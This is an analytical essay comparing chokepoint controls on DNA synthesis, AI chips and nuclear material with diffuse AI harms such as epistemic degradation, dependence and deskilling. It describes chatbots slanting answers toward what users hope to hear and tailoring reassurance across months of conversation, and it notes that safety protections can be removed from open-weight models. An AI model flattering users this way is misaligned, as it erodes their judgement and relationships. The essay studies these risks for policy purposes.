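# Why diffuse societal harms from AI resist the chokepoints used against weapons

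## What a chokepoint is and what makes a harm diffuse

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to several kinds of harm to society, some easier to block than others. Some dangers depend on a scarce physical product that only a few suppliers sell, such as synthetic DNA or the most powerful computer chips. Others, such as less well-founded beliefs or a growing reliance on machines, may build up through everyday use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. More than a billion people use chatbots, mostly in beneficial ways. Governments know much more about controlling a supply than about controlling a slow change in what people believe or can do for themselves.

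A laboratory that wants a gene can send its sequence to a supplier instead of extracting the gene from an organism. A gene-length piece of DNA arrives by post in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from a US engineering-biology consortium. Before shipping anything, the supplier knows who is ordering and exactly what they want. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from a Washington think tank, builds its case on those two facts. If the sequence belongs to smallpox and the customer has no laboratory, the supplier can refuse the order and call the police. Not every supplier looks that closely. The guide reports that a supplier shipped a short fragment of the Ebola genome to its writers' coworking space without asking any questions, though it had the chance to ask before shipping.

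A diffuse harm can build up over a year of one person's daily conversations with a chatbot. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of the quarrel and contains nothing that a content filter would stop. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may keep endorsing the same account and increasingly tailor its reassurance to what the user accepts. By the end of the year, the user may find it hard to imagine that the other person had a point, even though no single message stands out as one the company should have blocked.

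Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that every system drifts this way. Some evidence of drift comes from simulation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, a 2026 audit, used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play psychologically vulnerable users. Risk built up across the conversation, so filters that check one response at a time would mostly miss it. Language models also did the judging, so the audit is evidence about how chatbots behave but only weak evidence about what happens to people.

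A harm can also be diffuse because its signs are spread over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who alludes to mental health troubles ten times in one conversation with one who does so across ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is about the same, but ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, while ten weeks of them may mean that the user is getting worse. A reviewer who reads only one weekly session sees a single remark.

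### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step that nearly every path to a harm must pass through and that a few identifiable parties control. Many things meet only one of these conditions. Biologists of all kinds use pipettes, but pipettes are available everywhere, and a supplier can't tell from an order what the buyer plans to do. A government could restrict the special mice that scientists use to study coronaviruses, but an attacker could then switch to a pathogen that doesn't require them. Such a switch to another supplier, product or activity is called displacement, and it undoes many controls. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 possible points of intervention on the way to a biological weapon and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. IFP campaigns for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA, so this is an advocate's ranking, but the pipette and mouse examples make its reasoning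 easy to check.

DNA is a long molecule whose chemical units, called bases, carry an organism's genetic instructions. DNA synthesis means making that molecule to order from a written sequence, without copying it from an organism. This matters for weapons because a virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and the code can be short. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 bases, while a human has 3 billion. Many viral sequences are free online, so someone can rebuild a viral genome without a sample by buying DNA fragments and joining them in the right order. Microbiologists did this with poliovirus in 2002 for $300,000, and the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a weapon. The work still takes skill, and the worry is that AI will give more people that skill.

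The check at this point is synthesis screening, in which the supplier examines the order and the customer before making or shipping anything. An industry consortium and the US health department first set out recommendations for it in 2009 and 2010. Its reach depends on the share of suppliers that apply it, and the newest US policy covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* asks Congress to close that gap. The structure of the market helps, because only roughly 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

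AI also has a physical supply chain. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This requires AI chips, mostly graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training the most advanced models costs so much that only a few companies do it. They add that training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because a small model given more computing time for each answer can sometimes match a larger one.

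Whether an AI model has a chokepoint after it is built depends partly on who runs it. A provider is the company that runs an AI service and decides how it behaves by default, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. The provider can refuse a request, change the chatbot's tone for every user overnight, or switch off its memory of past sessions. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* lists safeguards on AI models as a "choke point" beside DNA synthesis. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so people can use it without going through a provider. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that a developer cannot reverse such a release and that users can remove the safety protections.

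### Diffuse harm

A diffuse harm is the sum of many small effects on many people, with no single act or culprit behind it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year of chatbot conversations raised each user's chance of drifting away from close friends by a tenth of a percentage point. Among a billion users, a million more people would drift away. Hardly anyone would notice the effect, and no doctor or court could tell which friendships were lost because of the chatbot.

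*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a related idea. It calls a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's goals or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent it. This is a useful test. Refusing the smallpox order stops that attempt, at least until the buyer finds another supplier, whereas deleting any one conversation from the year of chats would change the overall result very little.

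Such harms are hard to see even for people who look for them. Li and colleagues point first to the lack of any event that would draw attention. Cause is also hard to establish, since a user who grows more isolated may have turned to the chatbot because of the isolation, or the chatbot may have deepened it, or both. Measurement is difficult too, because researchers must choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, and an average can conceal a group that is doing badly. These difficulties don't establish that the harm exists, but they do make the absence of problems in individual replies poor evidence that it doesn't.

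Research priorities seem to reflect the difficulty. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI venues in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' cognition and mental health. They attribute the neglect partly to tangibility, since a slow loss of judgement can't be put into a dataset the way a toxic sentence can. They also cite commercial incentives, so measurement alone doesn't explain the neglect.

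The other complication is that any harm from chatbots comes through the same conversations as the benefits. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems*, an essay on AI policy, lists good reasons people use them, including making sense of information, keeping up relationships, creating things and coping with distress. The essay also warns against waiting for a medical diagnosis before counting something as harm, because attention and independent judgement can erode for months or years before a clinician would have anything to record.

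### Epistemic degradation and dependence

Epistemic degradation is a decline in how well people or a society form true beliefs, check claims and know whom to trust. For example, a man who has heard that a supplement prevents colds might ask a chatbot about it in a way that shows what he hopes to hear, get a fluent answer that favours that hope, and open none of the studies. Chatbots often slant their answers this way, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. His belief might be true, but he hasn't checked it, and if enough people stop checking, they will catch fewer false claims.

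Dependence is continued reliance on an AI system that weakens a person's skills, choices or other relationships. Someone who uses a chatbot every morning to plan meals relies on it, but isn't dependent if the habit weakens none of these. Dependence can be practical, as when someone can no longer begin a difficult letter without an AI-written draft, or emotional, as when a widower stops ringing his sister because the chatbot is always available.

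Bengio and colleagues describe emotional dependence as intense need and craving, along with unhealthy submission and patterns such as self-deception. It is a particular concern with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, but it can also develop when people start out using a chatbot for help with work. So far, a subset of users have shown signs of it.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. It doesn't require emotional attachment to the machine. A driver can lose the ability to navigate without feeling anything for the satellite navigation. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe deskilling as a gradual, partial loss through lack of use, and they distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is handing mental work to a tool. An adult who already knows arithmetic can offload it to a calculator with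 little or no damage. The loss does harm when the person still needs the skill. The more a system does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her point to AI. Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill at all.

Relying too heavily on a chatbot can lead to either condition, and public debate tends to conflate them. They need different tests and probably different remedies. A researcher can test for deskilling by taking the tool away and seeing how well the person performs. That test would reveal little about the widower, whose problem is whom he talks to. Making a chatbot less affectionate might help him but would not help the driver.

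### Where the line blurs

Many cases fall between the DNA order and the year of chats. A deliberate disinformation campaign has a culprit, perhaps a government agency, but its messages reach people through the same feeds and chatbots as everything else, and each message may shift a reader's beliefs only a little. Investigators can pursue the organisers, but doing so doesn't change the habits of checking and trusting information that made the campaign work.

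A widespread harm may also have a concentrated source. Goemans and colleagues describe a "monoculture" in which one or a few models become dominant, so a subtle flaw in one of them appears everywhere. If hundreds of millions of people get slightly slanted advice from the same model, the damage is diffuse, but one provider could correct the slant for all of them at once. This is the best reason to doubt that diffuse harms can never be controlled at a single point. Such a correction works only if somebody has identified the flaw, the provider is willing to fix it, and users do not move to a model that still has it.

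### What different kinds of evidence can show

A diffuse harm leaves no single event to investigate, so researchers have to combine evidence from studies with different weaknesses, and it is safer to weigh those studies by kind than to count how many are for and against. A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, for example to a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, so that researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the chatbot. As Mitchell and colleagues observe, such trials usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people who know that someone is logging their conversations may behave differently. A usage record, such as a provider's store of conversations, captures natural behaviour on a very large scale. It can reveal a dose-response pattern, in which an outcome changes with the amount of use. But researchers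 cannot tell from usage records alone whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots heavily, and providers keep most of the data to themselves. A natural experiment compares people affected by a law or event with people who weren't, as when one state restricts a product and its neighbour doesn't. It can show what a policy did to a whole population over years, provided that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can make that assumption plausible, but they can never observe whether it is true.

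## Theory: the conditions a chokepoint needs

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have stopped it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman used the word gatekeeper for a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign the company's books, because investors expect the signature.

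Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty on gatekeepers, and Zittrain (2006) applies them to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, the misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it. Second, gatekeepers must have too little incentive to intervene on their own. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and even if other sellers are available. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get them to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper who treats every client as a suspect damages its relationships with honest ones.

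Few duties meet that standard. A gatekeeper's duty adds to the penalties for the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer's firm, so it is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls such regimes "difficult if not impossible to justify", at least to policy makers who are wary of adding liability. That judgement concerns corporate wrongdoing, where a court can often fine the firm afterwards and compensate the people it cheated. It applies less to biological weapons, because a fine cannot undo an epidemic and someone prepared to start one may not care about prison.

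### A test with five parts

Serious misconduct and weak private incentives are reasons to want a gatekeeper. Whether one can succeed depends on its reliability, how easily it can detect misuse and the burden it places on innocent people, which together give five conditions to check. A gatekeeper is reliable against a determined buyer only if the input is scarce, suppliers are few and the harm cannot happen without passing the gatekeeper. Otherwise the buyer makes the input, finds another supplier or takes another route. Misuse is easy to detect only if the request itself reveals something about intent. Honest users should also lose little when a supplier delays, questions or refuses a request.

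| | DNA order | Chip shipment | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input scarce? | Largely: laboratories usually buy gene-length DNA from a specialist | Yes, for the most powerful chips | No: one more conversation costs almost nothing |
| Are suppliers few? | Roughly 200 companies | Yes: a handful of designers and manufacturers | A few large providers, plus anyone who runs an open-weight model |
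| Does a request reveal intent? | Often, through the sequence and the customer | Partly: it shows the buyer and the quantity but not the later use | Rarely: the harmful and the helpful conversation can be identical |
| Must the harm pass this point? | Largely, for someone who has no sample of the virus | For training the largest models, yes; for running existing ones, much less | No: the harm doesn't depend on any one conversation |
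| Do honest users lose little? | Yes, mostly some paperwork | It depends on the buyer and the country | No: refusals remove the benefit along with the risk |

Synthetic DNA meets the conditions well mainly because a gene sequence comes close to describing what the buyer means to make, which helps reveal intent. Its main weakness is that buyers can avoid screening by obtaining a natural sample or finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

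A chip shipment reveals less about the buyer's purpose. An order of ten thousand chips from an unknown company should raise questions, but a drug-discovery project and a weapons programme can use the same chips, and the buyer can put them to a new use years after delivery. Controls on chips also weaken as training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 used. A rule tied to a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to ever smaller organisations, and perhaps one day to individuals. Limiting the rule to the most capable models of the day would keep it manageable, but it would no longer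 cover systems that only match earlier frontier models.

A chatbot conversation meets almost none of these conditions. Zittrain, borrowing from Kraakman, distinguishes a bouncer, who turns people away on a few simple facts, from a chaperone, who knows a client over a long period and influences how the client behaves. A DNA supplier can be a bouncer, but catching the slow drift in a year of conversations takes a chaperone. Zittrain thought that a hard job for the operators of early online bulletin boards, who would have had to judge whether their members' posts were true. A company whose chatbot remembers past sessions is better placed because it has a long relationship with the user. But it has no rule for how much reassurance is too much, whereas an accountant knows what fraud looks like. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, lawmakers have the same trouble with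 psychological harm generally and can mistake enthusiasm for addiction or the reverse.

A deeper mismatch is that the theory requires a wrongdoer. A user who spends a year confiding in a chatbot is doing nothing wrong and, if harm results, is its victim. The company deals with that user directly rather than acting as an intermediary between two other parties. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct they could prevent, and that the traditional definition covers only misconduct by third parties. She found that definition too narrow for search engines and internet service providers, which control the flow of information to everyone. A chatbot provider resembles a traditional gatekeeper, such as an accountant, even less, because its own product writes the words and its revenue can rise with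 use.

### Many people at small risk

If requests reveal so little, a provider might instead screen people and protect the few who seem likely to come to harm. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) explained why that strategy can disappoint. He separated two questions that doctors tend to merge: why a person fell ill, and why a population has so much of the illness. Blood pressure varies about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, possibly for much the same reasons, but the whole London distribution is higher. Someone could fully explain why individual Londoners differ without knowing why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

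A cause is hardest to detect when it reaches everyone. Rose pointed out that if every adult smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot (2001) gives an example from a long-running study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers don't die of it. But 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. As people who never use chatbots become fewer and less typical, chatbot research may run into the same difficulty.

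Rose's best-known example concerns Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of any age group, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and therefore 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times that risk but only 13% of the cases, because they had about 1% of the babies. A British heart study gave a similar result. The 2% of men who had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors had a 22% risk of a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% for all the men. They had 12% of the heart attacks.

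The same logic applies to chatbots if risk is spread in a similar way. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users have five times the risk of everyone else. If each ordinary user has one unit of risk, then in every 100 users the two at high risk contribute 10 units and the other 98 contribute 98, so the two account for about 9% of cases. A provider that identified and excluded every high-risk user would still leave about 91% of the harm in place. To account for half of the cases, the 2% would need 49 times the ordinary risk. Some harms may be that concentrated, and for those it makes sense to search for vulnerable users. Rose's argument depends on how risk is spread, which can't be determined from theory.

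A small change in everyone can also cause more harm than its size suggests. Suppose, again as arithmetic and not as an estimate, that a trait such as reluctance to check claims follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that harm begins at a threshold 2 standard deviations above the mean. Then 2.28% of people are over the threshold. If the whole curve shifts upwards by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.9 standard deviations above the new mean, and 2.87% of people are over it. That is about 6 million more people per billion. The median person moves only to the old 54th percentile, a change too small for their friends to notice.

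The same average effect can do more harm when it is concentrated in a few users. If a random tenth of users moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move at all, the mean would still rise by 0.1 standard deviations. But 3.63% of people would now be over the line, an increase of nearly 14 million per billion, all of them in that tenth. A trial that reports only the average effect can't distinguish this case from the uniform shift, though a concentrated effect calls for finding the affected group and a uniform one calls for changing the product.

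Changing the product for everyone runs into what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. (The term now also covers the underlying finding that most cases can come from the many people at small risk.) Most people who fasten a seat belt would have arrived safely without it. Similarly, most users would notice no benefit from a less flattering chatbot, so they have little reason to ask for one, and a provider that made the change would get complaints long before thanks.

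Small harms from the remedy also add up across a population. Rose cites a World Health Organization trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, though its fatal complication rate was only about one per thousand per year. He argued that removing an abnormal exposure deserves some presumption of safety, whereas whoever proposes a new protective measure should bear the burden of proof. This distinction applies well to AI. Reducing flattery that a company's training introduced looks like removing an exposure, while a wellbeing monitor that reads everyone's conversations and interrupts some of them looks more like adding a protective measure such as the drug.

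### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) reached a related conclusion from international security in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, a bad person or a faulty system, and therefore on remedies aimed at that person or system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which technology changes the incentives and surroundings of everyone involved, and the danger stays roughly the same even if one of them behaves differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking which event set it off. On one disputed account of the First World War, railways that worked as intended still pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation because their timetables interlocked.

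Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples show that a harm can have both a structural cause and an identifiable culprit. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad while the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. Leaving the brake on could have prevented that death, so there was a single decision to change. The structural account adds a reason to expect other teams under the same pressure to make the same decision. Structural risks can also be concentrated. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and so tempt a state to strike first, which would be a structural cause with a sudden and very concentrated effect.

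Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves structural risks out of scope because each tends to need its own remedy, and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to create. It does note that better methods for training a model towards a chosen target would help regulators who want to set loosely defined standards. Leaving structural risks out is reasonable for a technical plan, but the paper's main defences block malicious users from dangerous capabilities and contain models that act against their developers' intent. Neither would catch harm that arises when a well-meaning user talks to a chatbot that behaves as its developer intended.

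Other theorists ask how small harms could add up to a very large one. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the second, lesser disruptions like manipulation and loss of trust interact and weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), propose a mechanism. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and people lose influence that did not depend on voting. Each replacement may make sense to the firm or ministry that chooses it.

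Both accounts reason from mechanisms and lack measurements of the whole process, and both need more than an accumulation of harms. Suppose a society takes on *a* units of damage each year and repairs a fixed share *r* of its total damage. The total then levels off at *a*/*r*. With one new unit a year and 20% repair, it levels off at five units, which may be bad but isn't collapse. For damage to run away, it must reduce the society's capacity for repair. Epistemic degradation could plausibly do this, because people who have stopped checking claims are less likely to notice that they have stopped. Whether the effect is strong enough is an empirical question, and the case for existential stakes depends on it far more than on the number of small harms.

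### Adaptation and resilience

If a control at one point won't work, a society can try to reduce the damage further along. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain in which an AI capability is developed, spreads, is used, causes a first harm and then has a wider impact. Controls on the early links change what AI can do or who has it, while adaptation takes the spread of AI as given and works on the later links. In their example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or seed its servers with false documents so that a theft is worth less (remedy). DNA screening is a form of avoidance, since it denies an attacker a resource whatever AI model the attacker has used, so a chokepoint can also be a form of adaptation.

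Bernardi and colleagues describe one case that comes close to diffuse harm, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because each handover looks efficient, until nobody can effectively oversee the result. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes roles until systems have proved trustworthy, human review of certain decisions, and shared incident reports that let institutions piece together a scattered pattern. These suggestions illustrate their framework, and they don't claim that any would work. The framework also begins with identifying the risk, and they concede that AI's causal role is much more indirect and diffuse than that of smoking or greenhouse gases. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood, so adaptation to a slow harm may come late even if it is the only option.

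The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), preferring resilience to restrictions on who can have powerful models, even for weapons risks. They argue that restrictions will leak because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that in the meantime restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. This is a strong argument against using AI models themselves as the chokepoint, because there are many ways around the restrictions and honest users lose a lot. It is much weaker against screening DNA orders, which leaves the models alone and burdens honest buyers little. Resilience to a pandemic is also expensive, and much of it starts to work only after people have begun to die. Giving up a good chokepoint for resilience would be a mistake.

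Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, distrusts restriction for a different reason. Paz argues that companies adapt to rules by splitting or relabelling a system so that it escapes a regulated category, and the harm moves to where fewer people are watching. Paz gives no data, and the claim is too general because displacement depends on whether a close substitute exists. Someone who dislikes a chatbot that has become more reserved can open another within a minute, but a buyer of smallpox genes may find no substitute.

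### Diffuse effects from a few makers

The best reply to this pessimism is that a widespread harm can still have only a few sources. Nearly everyone breathed the fumes of leaded petrol, yet its producers were few enough to regulate. If the damage comes from defaults that a few chatbot companies set, a government can likewise tell those companies to change their products, without inspecting any conversations.

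Copyright became harder to enforce when the sources of infringement became diffuse as well. Zittrain recounts that large-scale piracy required a business with copying equipment and distribution until networks made it possible "through the sum of minor favors among friends and strangers". A 1997 US law made even non-commercial sharing a crime, but enforcement budgets didn't keep pace and copying never fell back to its old level. After the Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, similar software kept circulating because the newest versions often had no central service to shut down. Open-weight models could make the supply of chatbots somewhat more diffuse too, though most users still depend on a provider today.

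So the objection is partly right. A product rule changes the dose for everyone, which is Rose's population strategy, but it doesn't restore a chokepoint in Kraakman's sense, because the maker is no longer a third party who refuses to help a wrongdoer. Unlike a weapons control, a product rule is useful even when it only partly succeeds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the providers of 80% of conversations adopt a better default, that the old default caused half of the harm, and that a tenth of the affected use moves to providers that kept it. The harm falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. If a weapons control screened the same 80% of a market, a weapon builder could defeat it entirely by finding one seller in the other 20%.

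Makers won't necessarily act without outside pressure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that some harms to groups are too small for any one person to take to court but large in total, so the threat of lawsuits puts less pressure on a company than the damage warrants. Rules for whole companies have limits too. Goemans and colleagues caution that such rules work poorly for open-weight models and where responsibility is scattered, that licensing can protect established firms from competitors, and that compliance can become a formality.

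The most important figure in the arithmetic is the share of harm, set at half, that comes from the default and would disappear with it. An experiment could estimate this share by randomly assigning people to the usual chatbot, a version with a different default, or no chatbot, and tracking their skills and relationships for months. If people using the altered version did nearly as well as those with no chatbot, the makers' choice of default would be the source, and a rule aimed at the makers could remove most of the harm. If people did equally badly with both versions, the cause would be the use itself. The share probably differs by harm. Providers can reduce flattery because it is a feature of the product. But even an honest, accurate and reserved chatbot can cause deskilling because it does the work for its users, and a provider could prevent that only by having it do less of what they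 came for.

Researchers would also need to follow people after a provider actually changes a chatbot's defaults, to see how many leave and what they use instead. An experiment that keeps participants on one chatbot can't show this. If most people stay, acting on a few makers is enough. If the heaviest users move to an open-weight model that still flatters them, the average across the remaining users will improve while the people at greatest risk drop out of the provider's data.

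## The record of controls on weapon materials, DNA and AI chips

Nuclear material comes closer than anything else to a textbook chokepoint. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check their stocks. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors have a quantity to check against. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do, though alliances are probably part of the reason. The controls have also failed several times. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in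 the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea expelled its inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several governments. A determined state can get around the controls even where the material is scarce and inspectors have had decades of practice. But the controls have mostly made the attempt slow, expensive and hard to hide, and no terrorist group has built a bomb.

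That is a fairer standard for DNA and chips than perfection would be.

### Why DNA synthesis came out on top

IFP ranked DNA synthesis above more than 200 other intervention points partly because so many threats depend on it, an order reveals so much about intent, and gene-length DNA is hard to make well. Customers such as gene-therapy developers need sequences with very few errors, which takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control. This difficulty also explains why the market has stayed small. By contrast, the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria is little more than digested milk protein, yeast extract and salt. Hobbyists make their own with bodybuilding supplements, so a rule for broth suppliers would achieve nothing. Roughly 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, with about 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

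The leading suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but many others haven't followed. IFP's explanation is that the supplier pays for the check while everybody else benefits. If someone did misuse DNA, investigators would struggle to trace it to a seller that kept no records, so a careless seller risks little. Comparing a sequence with a list of dangerous ones is now cheap and can be done with free software, but checking the customer costs more. In a study that IFP cites, checking each customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. On a $70 order, near the bottom of the usual range, those costs are 20% and less than 2% of the price.

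Tests have found gaps in screening, including at suppliers that said they screened.

IFP also cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how often someone would try to start an epidemic. The cost estimate is easier to believe, and the cost is low enough that screening would be worthwhile unless that guess were far too high.

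It is less certain how many people could use the DNA if they got it. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder whose staff wrote IFP's guide, helped pay for a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Those given access to language models from mid-2025 had no substantial advantage over the comparison group on the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though they did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Those models are now well over a year old, and IFP's guide predicts that no later trial of this kind will produce a null result.

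### How partial coverage can work

IFP thinks screening is useful even if one careless supplier fills the orders that careful ones refuse, because refusing orders (denial) is only one effect of access controls. Some people never place an order because they fear an investigation (deterrence). Others place one and leave a record that leads the police to them, even if the supplier has already shipped (monitoring).

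A simplified calculation shows how much depends on those other two effects. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier catches, and *q* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. A buyer who chooses suppliers at random succeeds on any one try with probability 1 − *ce*, and after a refusal tries again with probability 1 − *q*. The chance of eventual success is then

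*P* = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *q*)).

With *e* set at 90%, purely for illustration, the results are as follows.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Buyer always tries again (*q* = 0) | One refusal in five ends it (*q* = 0.2) | Half of refusals end it (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 66% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 36% | 18% |

If a refusal has no consequences, the sceptics are right that coverage hardly matters, because a patient buyer eventually gets through. If half of refusals end the attempt, coverage does matter, and each equal increase in coverage lowers the buyer's chance of success by more than the last. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers that chance by about 5 percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 80% lowers it by about 10.

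IFP's model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, has the same basic structure but adds people who are deterred before they order and people who find out which suppliers don't screen. In the model, patchy coverage brings almost no benefit, but gains come quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%. IFP's target for 2030 is 80% coverage, along with a requirement that 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restated those targets in November. IFP acknowledges that nothing special happens at exactly 80%. The model gives each step its own probability, and there is no known attack to check those probabilities against, so the shape of the curve deserves more trust than any point on it.

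Screening is much more effective when attackers don't know which suppliers do it. If half of all would-be attackers could tell which suppliers don't screen, the chance of success at 80% coverage in the table's last column would rise from 44% to 72%. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen, though such lists would reward the responsible ones.

Its main comparison is with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. This supports the point about deterrence but seems to conflict with the finding that patchy DNA screening is nearly useless. The results probably differ because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas someone who wants a virus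 has to succeed only once.

### The American screening policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening orders for DNA and RNA. It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened. Under the new policy, as NTI describes it, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who its customers are, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers and the software. The requirements take effect in stages, and all will be in force in October 2027.

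The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory and so bypass the mail-order suppliers. A new machine must run only jobs that verified software has approved, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. Acting now makes sense because few laboratories own such machines, and manufacturers can build controls into new designs far more easily than they can retrofit thousands of devices.

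A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But these penalties only affect those who rely on federal funding. A company or private individual who takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers that serve both groups may find it simpler to screen everyone, which the policy encourages but does not require. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to screen.

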